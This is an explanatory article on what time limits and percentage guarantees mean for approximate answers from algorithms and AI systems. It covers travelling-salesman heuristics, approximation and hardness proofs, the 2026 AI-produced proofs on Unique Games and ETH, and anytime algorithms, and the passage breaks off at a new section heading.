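# Approximate, time-limited question answering by AI systems and what its guarantees mean

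## What a time limit and a margin of a few percent mean for an answer

Approximate question answering means returning a good answer in place of the best or fully certain one, which would take too much work to find. It is time-limited when someone sets in advance how much work the system may do. Delivery planners, chess programs and AI chatbots all operate under such limits. Their answers usually come with two guarantees, that they will arrive by a certain time and that they will be close to right. Anyone can check the first with a clock. The second is harder to interpret, because "within 3 percent" has several meanings, and some guarantee much less than others.

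A budget is a limit set in advance on the seconds, computing steps, money or tokens a system may use to answer a question. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about a word or part of one. Latency is the time between asking a question and receiving the answer. If a system writes 50 tokens a second, a budget of 2,000 tokens allows 40 seconds of writing, but the latency will be longer if the question first waits in a queue. Token budgets matter most for reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before the final answer, so an operator can measure and cap their effort in tokens.

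In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The *Oracle AI* reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined how people might control and use an oracle.

### Where the 2–3 percent comes from

On 27 January of the same year, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford, asked LessWrong's readers for help. The request, which Stuart_Armstrong (2012), in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, posted for the institute, was for questions that one could safely put to an oracle. A commenter called Humbug thought that "what is 1+1?" would do. Another, James_Miller, wondered whether even that might set off an unlimited search for certainty. Humbug replied that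 a reasonable oracle would look for answers that it could find in a reasonable time and that would probably be "just 2–3% away from the optimal solution". (Whether such an oracle would be safe is a separate dispute, which the thread left open.)

Humbug gave no source for the sentence, but popular reference accounts of the travelling salesman problem describe modern route-finding methods in almost identical words, including "reasonable time" and "high probability". Humbug very probably took a statement about road maps and applied it to questions in general.

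The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. Twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips, and nobody knows a method that finds the shortest on every map in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of cities. Exact solutions exist for some large maps. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, cite a record 7,397-city solution that took three to four years of processor time. They compared heuristics, which are faster methods that find a good route but not necessarily the shortest, on maps of up to a million cities.

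2-Opt, one of the simplest methods for shortening a tour, starts from any complete tour, removes two links and reconnects the two pieces the other way round. It keeps the change if the tour gets shorter, and stops when no such exchange helps. 3-Opt exchanges up to three links at a time. The Lin-Kernighan algorithm makes longer chains of exchanges, even if the tour temporarily gets longer. On a 150 MHz processor of the 1990s, it took less than 45 minutes for a million cities. All three methods stop at a tour that their own kind of exchange can't improve, without determining how far that tour is from the best one.

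To measure how much longer a tour was than the shortest possible one, the experimenters needed the shortest tour's length, which nobody knew for large maps. They used the Held-Karp lower bound instead, which is the length of the shortest solution to a looser version of the problem. This version allows fractions of a link, as long as the fractions at each city add up to two and every group of cities stays sufficiently connected to the rest. Every real tour also satisfies these looser rules, so no tour can be shorter than the bound. On random maps, the shortest tour is only about 0.7 percent longer than the bound.

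Johnson and McGeoch report these average excesses over the bound, in percent:

| Heuristic | Random points in the plane, 1,000,000 cities | Large maps from TSPLIB, a library of test cases | Random distances, 31,623 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Opt | 4.9 | 6.9 | 150 |
| 3-Opt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 80 |
| Lin-Kernighan | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.9 |

The first column shows the familiar 2 to 3 percent. Allowing for the 0.7 percent, 3-Opt's tours were about 2.3 percent longer than the true optimum and Lin-Kernighan's about 1.3 percent. The same programs did somewhat worse on TSPLIB, which includes many circuit-board layouts and maps of real cities. In the last column, each distance is an independent random number, so a detour through a third city can be shorter than the direct link. Such maps have no apparent practical use, but they show how much a heuristic's results depend on the maps it is tested on.

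The survey usually cited for the 2–3 percent figure, *Traveling salesman problem heuristics* (Rego, Gamboa and colleagues, 2011), also reports averages. One fast variant of Lin-Kernighan averaged 2.52 percent on evenly scattered cities but 5.35 percent on clustered ones, probably because the search tends to stay inside one cluster after removing a link between two. The margin also depends on the time allowed. On 31,623 evenly scattered cities, the fast variant averaged 2.72 percent in about 3 seconds, while a much more thorough one reached 0.83 percent in 7,819 seconds. The 2–3 percent figure is now dated for this problem. A later paper, *popmusic for the travelling salesman problem*, reports that good heuristics come within a fraction of a percent of the optimum for millions of cities.

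The meaning of a percentage margin also depends on what the answer is compared with. Researchers who tested random maps often compared their tours with an estimate of the expected best length, and the two most quoted estimates were too high. According to Johnson and McGeoch, this made many claims of closeness to the optimum too optimistic by 5 percent or more, which is larger than the whole margin discussed here. David Johnson went through the alternatives in a 2008 talk, with slides hosted by the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences. A ratio to the optimum requires a known optimum, while a ratio to the best solution found so far changes whenever someone finds a better one. For many problems, nobody has a computable bound like Held and Karp's. DIMACS's *Results Page*, from an open challenge for route-finding programs, lists the excess over the Held-Karp bound and, where the optimum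 is known closely enough, the excess over the optimum too.

### The next route

For a large map of random points, a good average predicts the next result quite well, because the variation between such maps shrinks as they grow. That is why Johnson and McGeoch could use a single map at a million cities. But a courier's stops are not random points, and the table has no column for them.

Smaller changes, such as a different starting tour, also affect the margin. On random 1,000-city maps, 3-Opt's margin averaged 3.1 percent when it started from tours built by always adding the shortest available link. It averaged 5.0 percent when it started from tours built by the Clarke-Wright method, even though those tours were shorter.

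The worst case is far worse than anything in these tests. *On the Approximation Ratio of the k-Opt and Lin-Kernighan Algorithm* (Zhong, 2019) cites a proof that a 2-Opt tour of n cities can be up to √(n/2) times as long as the best one, even when no detour is shorter than the direct link. For a million cities that is about 700 times as long, whereas the measured average excess was 4.9 percent. The proof allows an adversary to pick both the distances and the starting tour, and the distances need not come from points in a plane. Delivery planners should not expect a result this bad, but the average excess on random maps does not rule it out.

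### Percent of what?

A route can be 3 percent longer than the best route because both have a length. This is a percentage of value. Many questions have nothing comparable. If somebody asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, the answer "Sydney" is wrong, but not 3 percent off in any useful sense. The same is true of whether two drugs are safe together, or which line of a program contains the bug. For these questions, we can only give the percentage of answers that were wrong, such as three out of 100.

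A percentage margin doesn't make sense for some numerical answers, such as dates. The first Moon landing was in 1969, and a margin of 3 percent on that number would allow 1910, because the percentage depends on where the calendar starts counting. The margin for a date makes sense in years.

The percentage by which answers are off and the percentage of answers that are wrong can't be converted into each other. A planner whose every route is 3 percent too long has given no correct answers if only the shortest route counts as correct, while a question-answering system that is wrong 3 times in 100 may be wildly wrong on those three. So Humbug's figure for routes loses its meaning when applied to a large share of the questions people would want to ask an oracle.

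### Four meanings of "within 3 percent"

Even where the unit is clear, the phrase can stand for four different commitments.

1. A bound for every input. The approximation ratio of an algorithm is the worst possible value of its answer divided by the value of the best answer, over all inputs. If the ratio is 1.03 and the best route on some map is 1,000 km, the algorithm returns at most 1,030 km, and this holds even on a map that an opponent designed to defeat it. Proven ratios for practical methods are usually much looser than this.

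2. A bound proved for this answer. A program returns a route of 1,030 km together with a proof that no route is shorter than 1,000 km. The optimality gap, meaning the difference between the answer in hand and a proven bound on the best possible answer, is then 3 percent. Johnson and McGeoch give a real case, an 85,900-city map for which Lin-Kernighan found, in about seven minutes, a tour within 1.6 percent of the Held-Karp bound. That figure holds for that tour, whatever the algorithm does on other maps.

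3. A bound on the error rate over a population of questions. Of all the questions that come from some stated source, the system answers at most 3 percent wrongly. A help desk that receives 10,000 such questions a day should expect no more than about 300 wrong answers. The bound does not identify them, and it says nothing about how bad they are. It also lapses if a different kind of question starts to arrive.

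4. A past average. Ten earlier routes were, on average, 3 percent too long. Perhaps nine of them were 1 percent too long and the tenth was 21 percent too long.

The 2–3 percent figure is an average from past tests of the heuristic. With a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour for each map, the tests also limit how far each computed tour can be from optimal, but they give no such limit for a map that hasn't been tested. Humbug's "high probability" would need a bound on the error rate, counting any route more than 3 percent too long as an error.

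An average gives only a weak bound of this sort. Let X be the percentage by which a route exceeds the optimum. X can't be negative, so Markov's inequality applies, which in this case is

P(X ≥ a) ≤ (average of X) / a.

If the routes in a population are on average 3 percent too long, then at most half are 6 percent or more too long, and at most three in ten are 10 percent or more too long. At 3 percent the same bound is 100 percent, so the average alone doesn't determine how often a route exceeds that margin. A tighter bound would require the spread of the results as well as their average.

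### What happens over many steps

People and programs often use answers in sequence. An AI system that books a trip or repairs a piece of software may ask itself dozens of small questions, each resting on the last, and one wrong answer can spoil the result. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that failures are independent of each other, and that the task succeeds only if all n steps do. The chance of success is then pⁿ. At 97 percent per step:

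- 10 steps all succeed about 74 percent of the time;
- 30 steps, about 40 percent;
- 100 steps, about 5 percent.

If each step succeeds 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that every step succeeds drops below one half at the 23rd step. To have a 97 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a failure, the system could fail on only about one step in 3,300.

This calculation depends heavily on errors being independent, and real errors often cluster. If a system misunderstands the task, all the steps may go wrong together. In the extreme case, where either every step fails or none does, 30 steps succeed 97 percent of the time. At the other extreme, failures never coincide, so each one ruins a different run, and 30 steps that each fail 3 percent of the time ruin 90 percent of runs. If we know only that each step succeeds 97 percent of the time, the success rate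 of a 30-step task could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 97 percent. For 100 steps, the lower end is zero.

Checking each step can make a long chain of steps much more reliable. Suppose a test catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct result, and the system repeats each rejected step until it passes, with every attempt independent of the others. The error rate per step then falls from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent, and the chance that 100 steps are all correct is about 73 percent. This only works where answers can be checked, and it uses some of the available time.

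Percentage errors in value don't build up when results are added. Thirty daily routes, each 3 percent too long, add up to a month of driving that is 3 percent too long. The error builds up only if each result multiplies the one before it. In a chain of thirty such estimates, each 3 percent too high, the final number is about 2.4 times the correct value.

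## Mathematical proofs of how close a fast algorithm must come

Only a proof can establish a bound for every input, because tests can never cover them all. Computer scientists have proved such bounds for many optimisation problems. For many others, they have proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a certain margin of the best one. Almost all of those proofs rest on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP.

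A fast algorithm here means one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. An algorithm that takes n³ steps takes a million for 100 items and eight times as many for 200. An algorithm that tries every possible selection takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 items and doubles with each further item. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. P is the class that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard. Most experts believe the assumption that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

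The approximation ratio for routes is never below 1. When a problem asks for the largest value instead of the smallest, the ratio is at most 1, so a ratio of 0.95 means the algorithm always achieves at least 95 percent of the best value.

### The knapsack problem, where the user picks the margin

Suppose a question-answering system has found 100 passages that might help with a question, but the language model writing the answer can read only 8,000 tokens of them. Each passage has a length and a relevance score, and the system should pick the set that has the highest total score within the token limit. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can come as close to the best total as the user likes. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published the first such method in 1975, and textbooks usually give a simpler version.

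First remove every passage that is too long to fit by itself. Let V be the highest score among the rest, n their number, and ε (epsilon) the fraction of the best total that the user is willing to lose. Then:

1. Set K = εV/n. Divide each score by K and round down to a whole number. No rounded score is greater than n/ε.
2. Go through the passages one at a time. For each possible total t of rounded scores, keep a record of the shortest set of passages that reaches it. A new passage with rounded score r and length w improves the record for t if w plus the old record for t − r is shorter than the old record for t.
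3. Return the set with the highest total whose length is within the limit.

Step 2 solves the rounded problem exactly without trying every selection, because the system only needs to record the shortest set of passages that reaches each total. No total exceeds n × n/ε, and the system updates each record once per passage, so this takes about n³/ε operations.

To see what the rounding costs, let O be the best set under the original scores and S the set that the algorithm returns. Write score( ) for a set's original total and rounded( ) for its rounded one. Then

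score(S) ≥ K · rounded(S) ≥ K · rounded(O) ≥ score(O) − nK = score(O) − εV ≥ (1 − ε) · score(O).

The first inequality holds because rounding never raises a score, and the second because S is the best set for the rounded scores. The third holds because O contains at most n passages, and rounding lowers each one's score by less than K. The last holds because the top-scoring passage fits on its own, so the best set is worth at least V.

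With 100 passages, a highest score of 100 points and an ε of 5 percent, K is 0.05 points. Rounding loses at most 0.05 points per passage, or 5 points in all. The best set is worth at least 100 points, so the loss is at most 5 percent. The running time is 100³/0.05, or about 20 million steps. A margin of 1 percent takes about 100 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in roughly a second.

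With B steps available, the system can guarantee a margin of about n³/B for any scores and lengths, for example about 2 percent with 50 million steps. Each further decimal place of precision takes ten times as many steps.

### Routes

Routes are harder to approximate, and how much harder depends on the distances. If the distances can be any numbers, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any constant factor unless P = NP, as Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026) note in the survey of earlier results in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*. The standard proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network of n cities has a round trip that visits each city once using only the network's roads. Every road is given a length of 1, and every missing road a length of 1,000n. If the round trip exists, the best tour has length n. If it doesn't, every tour must use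 a missing road and is longer than 1,000n. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the best tour would therefore solve the NP-hard problem, and the same proof works for any other constant.

Such distances violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct link is never longer than a detour through a third city. With that rule, a factor of 2 is easy to prove, and *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* (Azarmehr and Behnezhad, 2026) gives the argument. The minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the cities. It can't be longer than the best tour, because that tour minus one link also connects all the cities. A walk around the tree uses every link twice, and skipping cities already visited never makes the walk longer. The result is a tour at most twice as long as the tree, and therefore at most twice as long as the best tour.

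Nicos Christofides got the factor down to 3/2 in 1976. Anatoliy Serdyukov had the same idea independently in the Soviet Union at around the same time, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Master of the Traveling Salesperson Problem Finds His Own Path* (2026). Christofides' method takes only the cities where the tree has an odd number of links and joins them in pairs, keeping the total length of the added links as short as possible, instead of doubling the whole tree. Every city then has an even number of links, so a walk can use each link exactly once. A loop that visits just the odd cities, in the order of the best tour, is no longer than that tour. Its links, taken alternately, form two pairings, and the shorter one is at most half as long as the best tour. The tree and the pairing together are at most 3/2 as long as the best tour.

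This record stood for more than 40 years. The shortest tree sometimes has many dead ends, and repairing them adds a lot of distance. Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2024), in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*, therefore start from a randomly chosen tree. Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026), in *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*, give the resulting bound as 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶. If the best route is 1,000 km long, this improves the guarantee by 10⁻³⁰ metres, much less than the width of a proton. The improvement is too small to matter to a courier, but it shows that a fast algorithm can have a guarantee better than 3/2.

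Many researchers suspect that, with the triangle inequality, the best tour is never more than 4/3 times as long as the Held-Karp bound, which comes from a looser version of the problem. A proof of this four-thirds conjecture would immediately give a way to estimate the best length to within a third, but not a way to find a route. In July 2026 Jin and colleagues described the conjecture as open and noted that the random-tree method does no better than 11/8 on some maps. Cook, Hougardy and Petrich (2026), in *Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP*, found further support for the conjecture on small maps and extended the list of cases needed for such a check to 14 cities. They also found that the published lists for 11 and 12 cities lacked 23 cases. The gap on random maps is far smaller than a third, so the conjecture concerns very unusual maps.

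For points in the plane with straight-line distances, a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any fixed margin of the shortest tour. Sanjeev Arora's scheme from the 1990s cuts the map into nested squares, lets the tour cross their sides only at a limited number of fixed points, and finds the best such tour by working up from the smallest squares. Precision takes far more time here than for the knapsack problem, because the time grows like n(log n)^(c/ε) for n cities, margin ε and some constant c. Even with c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, 1,000 cities would take about 10²³ steps at 5 percent and about 10¹⁰³ at 1 percent. In 2021 Sándor Kisfaludi-Bak, Jesper Nederlof and Karol Węgrzycki reduced the time to n log n times 2^(c/ε), which is much better but still exponential in 1/ε.

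A courier's working day has a different structure because each stop takes time. Liu and colleagues study maps on which every detour is longer than the direct link by at least some fixed proportion, and adding a service time at each stop produces such maps. Their algorithm guarantees a courier who spends 20 minutes at every stop, and never drives more than 4 minutes between two stops, a total time within 10 percent of the shortest possible. The previous guarantee was about 17 percent. Both figures are much lower than Christofides' 50 percent, but most of the total here is service time that no route can avoid. With 20 stops, 10 percent of the day is at least 40 minutes, which is half the maximum possible driving time.

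Some time limits are too short even to read the input. A map of a million cities has about 5 × 10¹¹ distances. Azarmehr and Behnezhad prove that an algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest tour to within a factor slightly below 2 while looking up a share of the distances that shrinks toward zero as the number of cities grows. The estimate is guaranteed to be that close only with probability at least 2/3, and the algorithm doesn't produce a route. They also cite a proof by Chen, Kannan and Khanna that any algorithm that estimates the length to within less than some fixed margin has to look up at least a fixed share of all the distances, however many cities there are. This limit holds whether or not P equals NP, because it concerns only what an algorithm can infer without reading the rest of the distances.

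### Proofs that closeness is out of reach

For maps where every distance is either 1 or 2, Liu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to do better than a factor of 2639/2634, a margin of about 0.19 percent. The best polynomial-time guarantee for these maps is 8/7, or about 14 percent, and nobody knows where the true limit lies between the two.

Proofs like this need a gap between good and bad cases. In the argument about missing roads, the gap was easy to create because the lengths could be anything. Most problems don't allow that. Suppose someone translates a hard yes-or-no question into a list of a million conditions that can all be met together exactly when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, some solution may still meet 999,999 of them, so an algorithm with a 1 percent margin can't tell the two cases apart.

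The gap comes from the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem of the early 1990s. The theorem is easiest to state for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition has the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" with at most three parts. A polynomial-time procedure turns any such list into a new one. If some setting meets all the old conditions, some setting meets all the new ones. Otherwise, every setting breaks at least a fixed fraction ρ of the new conditions. An algorithm that always met more than a fraction 1 − ρ of the largest possible number of conditions could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT.

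This also explains the name. Someone who claims to have a solution can write out the values of the new variables as a proof. A checker who picks one condition at random and reads only its three values catches a false claim with probability at least ρ. After k independent picks, the chance of missing it is at most (1 − ρ)ᵏ, however long the proof is.

Johan Håstad obtained a much larger gap for a related problem, and Liu and colleagues start from that result. In this problem, each condition is an equation that fixes whether the sum of three variables, each 0 or 1, is even or odd. It is NP-hard to distinguish lists in which 99.9 percent of the equations can hold together from lists in which at most 50.1 percent can. Setting the variables by coin flips satisfies half of the equations on average. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better result than coin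 flips, even when a nearly perfect answer exists. The problem is hard only when some equations conflict, because ordinary algebra quickly finds a solution if all of them can hold together.

### The Unique Games theorem

For many other problems, a wide gap remained between what algorithms guaranteed and what anyone had proved impossible. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives two examples. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best algorithm guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum, and earlier NP-hardness proofs ruled out only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.94. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every link. Algorithms guaranteed a set within a factor of 2 of the smallest, and the proofs ruled out only factors below √2, or about 1.41.

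The factor of 2 has a short proof. The algorithm picks any link that the set doesn't touch yet, adds both of its ends to the set, and repeats until no such link is left. The picked links share no ends, and the smallest set that touches every link must contain at least one end of each, so the algorithm's set is at most twice as large as the smallest one.

The 0.878 comes from a 1995 algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson. It gives every node a direction in a high-dimensional space so that linked nodes point as far apart as possible, a step that can be done almost perfectly in polynomial time. Then it cuts the space in half at random through the centre. Two linked nodes whose directions differ by an angle θ (in radians) end up on opposite sides with probability θ/π, and their link adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to an upper bound on the best division. The probability divided by the link's addition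 to the bound is always at least about 0.878, with the minimum at about 134 degrees.

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would settle whether 0.878 was just the best ratio anyone had found, along with many similar questions. According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), Khot wanted to know whether colouring a network gets easier with many more colours than it needs, say 100 for a network that needs four. In a Unique Games problem, every link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other, and the aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. If all the rules are compatible, this is easy to do by trying each colour at one node and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that a small amount of conflict makes the problem extremely hard. The conjecture is that for every ε above zero, there is a number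 of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can hold from networks where at most a fraction ε can. With ε at 1 percent, this means distinguishing networks where 99 percent of the rules can hold from networks where at most 1 percent can.

OpenAI published a proof by one of its models on 6 October 2026, as part of a larger release. Xie counts 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems in that release in *What the Machine Invented* (2026). The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper close to unreadable and called its central construction "alien craziness". At that point, confidence in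 the theorem was based mainly on the computer check.

Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell had already shown that, if the Unique Games conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm beats 0.878 for Max-Cut unless P = NP. Khot and Oded Regev had shown that, under the same conditions, none achieves a factor below 2 for vertex cover. Prasad Raghavendra had shown that the conjecture implies that methods like Goemans and Williamson's give the best achievable ratio for every problem about satisfying as many conditions of a fixed type as possible. All of these are now theorems. Moshkovitz also noticed that OpenAI's paper proves the results for Max-Cut and for Raghavendra's general class directly, without using the Unique Games theorem. If a company promises 90 percent of the best division of any network, its software must exceed polynomial time or break the promise on some networks,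 unless P = NP.

### What the new 3-SAT algorithms changed

A user with a large budget might accept an algorithm that exceeds polynomial time, but would want to know by how much. Researchers mostly answered this with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed ε above zero, any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case.

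The hypothesis is false. An OpenAI model found a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026, Lean confirmed it the next day, and the company announced it on 26 October, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, which is still enough. Anthropic published a separate refutation within hours. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

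2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, but extremely slowly. The fastest earlier algorithm took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n). If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the new bound would be better only for formulas with more than 2⁵⁵⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) notes that Anthropic's paper explicitly makes no claim about solving formulas in practice.

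None of the "unless P = NP" results depended on ETH, so the PCP theorem, the Unique Games theorem and the limits for Max-Cut, vertex cover and routes still stand. Claims about how much more than polynomial time an algorithm needs did depend on it. For example, ETH implied that finding the smallest vertex cover exactly takes time exponential in the number of nodes. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the new algorithms carry over to that problem and to several others. It isn't clear that they carry over when the chosen nodes must form one connected piece, because the natural translation into 3-SAT then needs about n log n variables for n nodes, and the extra log n factor more than cancels the saving.

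Brunner and colleagues recover most of the lost results from a weaker assumption. The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps or fewer, for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are slower than that. The hypothesis still implies that no algorithm can guarantee coming within some fixed margin of the best answer to the version of 3-SAT that asks to meet as many of m conditions as possible, even with 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps. Near that margin, extra computing therefore helps little in the worst case until the number of steps is almost exponential.

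Some proofs about approximation did get weaker. One concerns finding the k nodes of a network with the most links among them. ETH ruled out polynomial-time algorithms with a factor of n^(1/(log log n)^c), for some constant c, while the older hypothesis rules out only smaller factors, of the form 2^((log n)^(1−ε)). Kisfaludi-Bak and colleagues had argued that their scheme for points in the plane depends optimally on the margin. Their argument assumed a strengthened form of ETH, so it has lost its basis too.

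*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that two related conjectures were disproved in the same month. One of them implied that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. The first new algorithm takes n^1.9992 steps, which for a million numbers would save about 1 percent if the constant factors were equal.

### Probabilities

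A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, such as diseases and symptoms, with a table for each fact that gives its probability for every combination of the facts it directly depends on. A typical use is to calculate how likely a disease is, given the observed symptoms. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that computing even a rough answer is NP-hard in general. Always answering "50 percent" guarantees an error of at most 50 percentage points, but by their theorem no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 49 points unless P = NP.

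The proof encodes a 3-SAT problem as a network. Each variable becomes a fair coin, and one further fact, F, is true exactly when the coins meet all the conditions. The proof assumes an algorithm that can estimate the probability that a variable is true, given F, with an error of less than 50 percentage points. If the estimate for the first variable is at least 50 percent, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has that variable true. If the estimate is below 50 percent, the true probability is below 100 percent, so some solution has it false. The procedure fixes the variable at that value and moves on to the next. After n estimates, one for each variable, it has found a solution if one exists, and checking the result takes little time.

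The evidence causes the difficulty. Without it, one can simulate the network repeatedly and count how often the fact comes out true. About 2,050 simulations put the estimate within 3 percentage points with 95 percent probability, whatever the size of the network. With evidence, the simple version of this method must discard every simulation that does not match it. If the observed symptoms occur together in one case in a million, the method needs about two billion simulations, and in Dagum and Luby's networks F can be arbitrarily rare. In 1997 they gave an efficient randomised method for networks with no conditional probabilities close to zero. Their hardness theorem therefore applies to networks with near-certain rules, and a medical network with only moderate probabilities may be much easier.

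### Close in value, different in content

An algorithm with a proven ratio may still not give users the answer they want. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues raised this problem about theories of the mind, which often describe thinking as the search for a best explanation or a most coherent set of beliefs. When critics object that this search is NP-hard, defenders reply that people only approximate the best answer. In *Intractability and Approximation of Optimization Theories of Cognition* (2012), van Rooij and Todd Wareham distinguish closeness in value from closeness in structure, meaning the content of the answer. An explanation may be almost as probable as the best one and still name a different cause.

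A small case shows how far apart the two can be. A hundred witnesses sit in a circle, and each pair of neighbours contradict each other, so that exactly one of the two is telling the truth. We know that the first witness is truthful. The only answer that respects all 100 contradictions makes every second witness truthful. Now consider an answer that follows this pattern for the first 50 witnesses and reverses it for the rest. It respects 98 of the 100 contradictions, and so comes within 2 percent of the best value. But it is wrong about 50 witnesses out of 100, no better than guessing. (This is Max-Cut on a ring, which is easy to solve exactly.)

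Whether a near-optimal answer must also resemble the best answer depends on the use. A delivery company that gets a route 2 percent longer than the best one doesn't care if the streets come in a completely different order. A court needs to know which witnesses are lying, not how many contradictions a theory of the case accounts for. A guarantee about content would have to limit the number of wrong statements directly, which a ratio in value doesn't do.

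### Typical inputs and missing measures

A worst-case ratio is a poor guide to which method works best on ordinary inputs. In Johnson and McGeoch's tests on random maps, Christofides' method averaged about 10 percent over the Held-Karp bound, while 3-Opt, which has no comparable guarantee, averaged about 3 percent. Hardness proofs are similarly limited. They establish that difficult inputs exist, usually by building them out of 3-SAT formulas, but not how often such inputs turn up in a courier's work. They also concern how running time grows with input size, so they don't rule out solving small cases exactly. Exact programs can find the smallest vertex cover of a 50-node network at once.

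Probabilistic analysis can replace the worst case with an average, but only if someone specifies how the inputs arise. This is simple for points scattered at random over a square, but nobody has a mathematical description of how the questions people type into a chatbot arise.

People also don't agree on how to score the fairness of a summary or the quality of legal advice, so there is no accepted score to prove a ratio for. A developer can invent one, but the theorem then applies only to that score. The knapsack scheme will choose passages whose total relevance is within 5 percent of the best total, but it simply adds up the relevance of each passage, so two passages with the same content both count in full. If the best set scores 600 points, the system can fall 30 points short, so it could leave out a 30-point passage containing the only mention of the date the user asked for.

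## The theory of when to stop computing

The proofs about approximation don't establish how much computing an answer is worth. In the knapsack example, reducing the margin from 2 percent to 1 percent takes another 50 million steps. Whether the smaller margin is worth the extra time depends on what the user does with the answer and what is lost by waiting.

Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found AI research, argued that people have too little time and thinking power to find the best option. Instead they satisfice, which means they set an aspiration level in advance and take the first option that reaches it. Somebody selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer of at least $300,000. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that satisficing describes many real decisions but gives designers no general method for building a system. Simon also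 named a more demanding goal, the best decision "net of computational costs", which counts the computation used to reach a decision against the decision's value.

In the late 1980s, AI researchers turned that goal into a design problem. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced anytime algorithms, which return their best answer so far whenever a user stops them. Eric Horvitz developed nearly the same idea, which he called flexible computation. 2-Opt is an anytime algorithm because it always has a complete tour to return, but somebody still has to decide when to stop it.

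### Performance profiles and the price of delay

Dean and Boddy's performance profile plots the expected quality of an algorithm's answer against its computing time. Developers obtain it by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording the quality at regular intervals. Quality can mean the probability that the answer is right, its closeness to the exact answer, or its level of detail (Zilberstein, 1994, *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*). A medical program, for example, might make its answer more detailed by replacing "an infection" with the name of a bacterium.

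Suppose that an algorithm's expected quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/10), where 1 is a perfect answer. A perfect answer is worth 100 cents, a half-good one 50 cents, and each second of delay costs 2 cents. The expected net value of stopping after t seconds is then

100(1 − e^(−t/10)) − 2t.

The sixteenth second adds 2.12 cents' worth of quality, more than the 2 cents it costs. The seventeenth adds only 1.92 cents' worth, so the best plan is to stop after 16 seconds. (In continuous time, the gain per second equals the cost when 10e^(−t/10) = 2, which gives 16.1 seconds.) The answer then has an expected quality of 80 percent and a net value of about 48 cents. Waiting for 30 seconds would raise the quality to 95 percent but lower the net value to 35 cents.

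The 20 percent margin in this example depends on the price of time. If a second cost only 1 cent, the best stopping time would be 23 seconds and the expected quality would be 90 percent. An operator who requires 80 percent quality regardless of the price of time is satisficing.

### Monitoring the run

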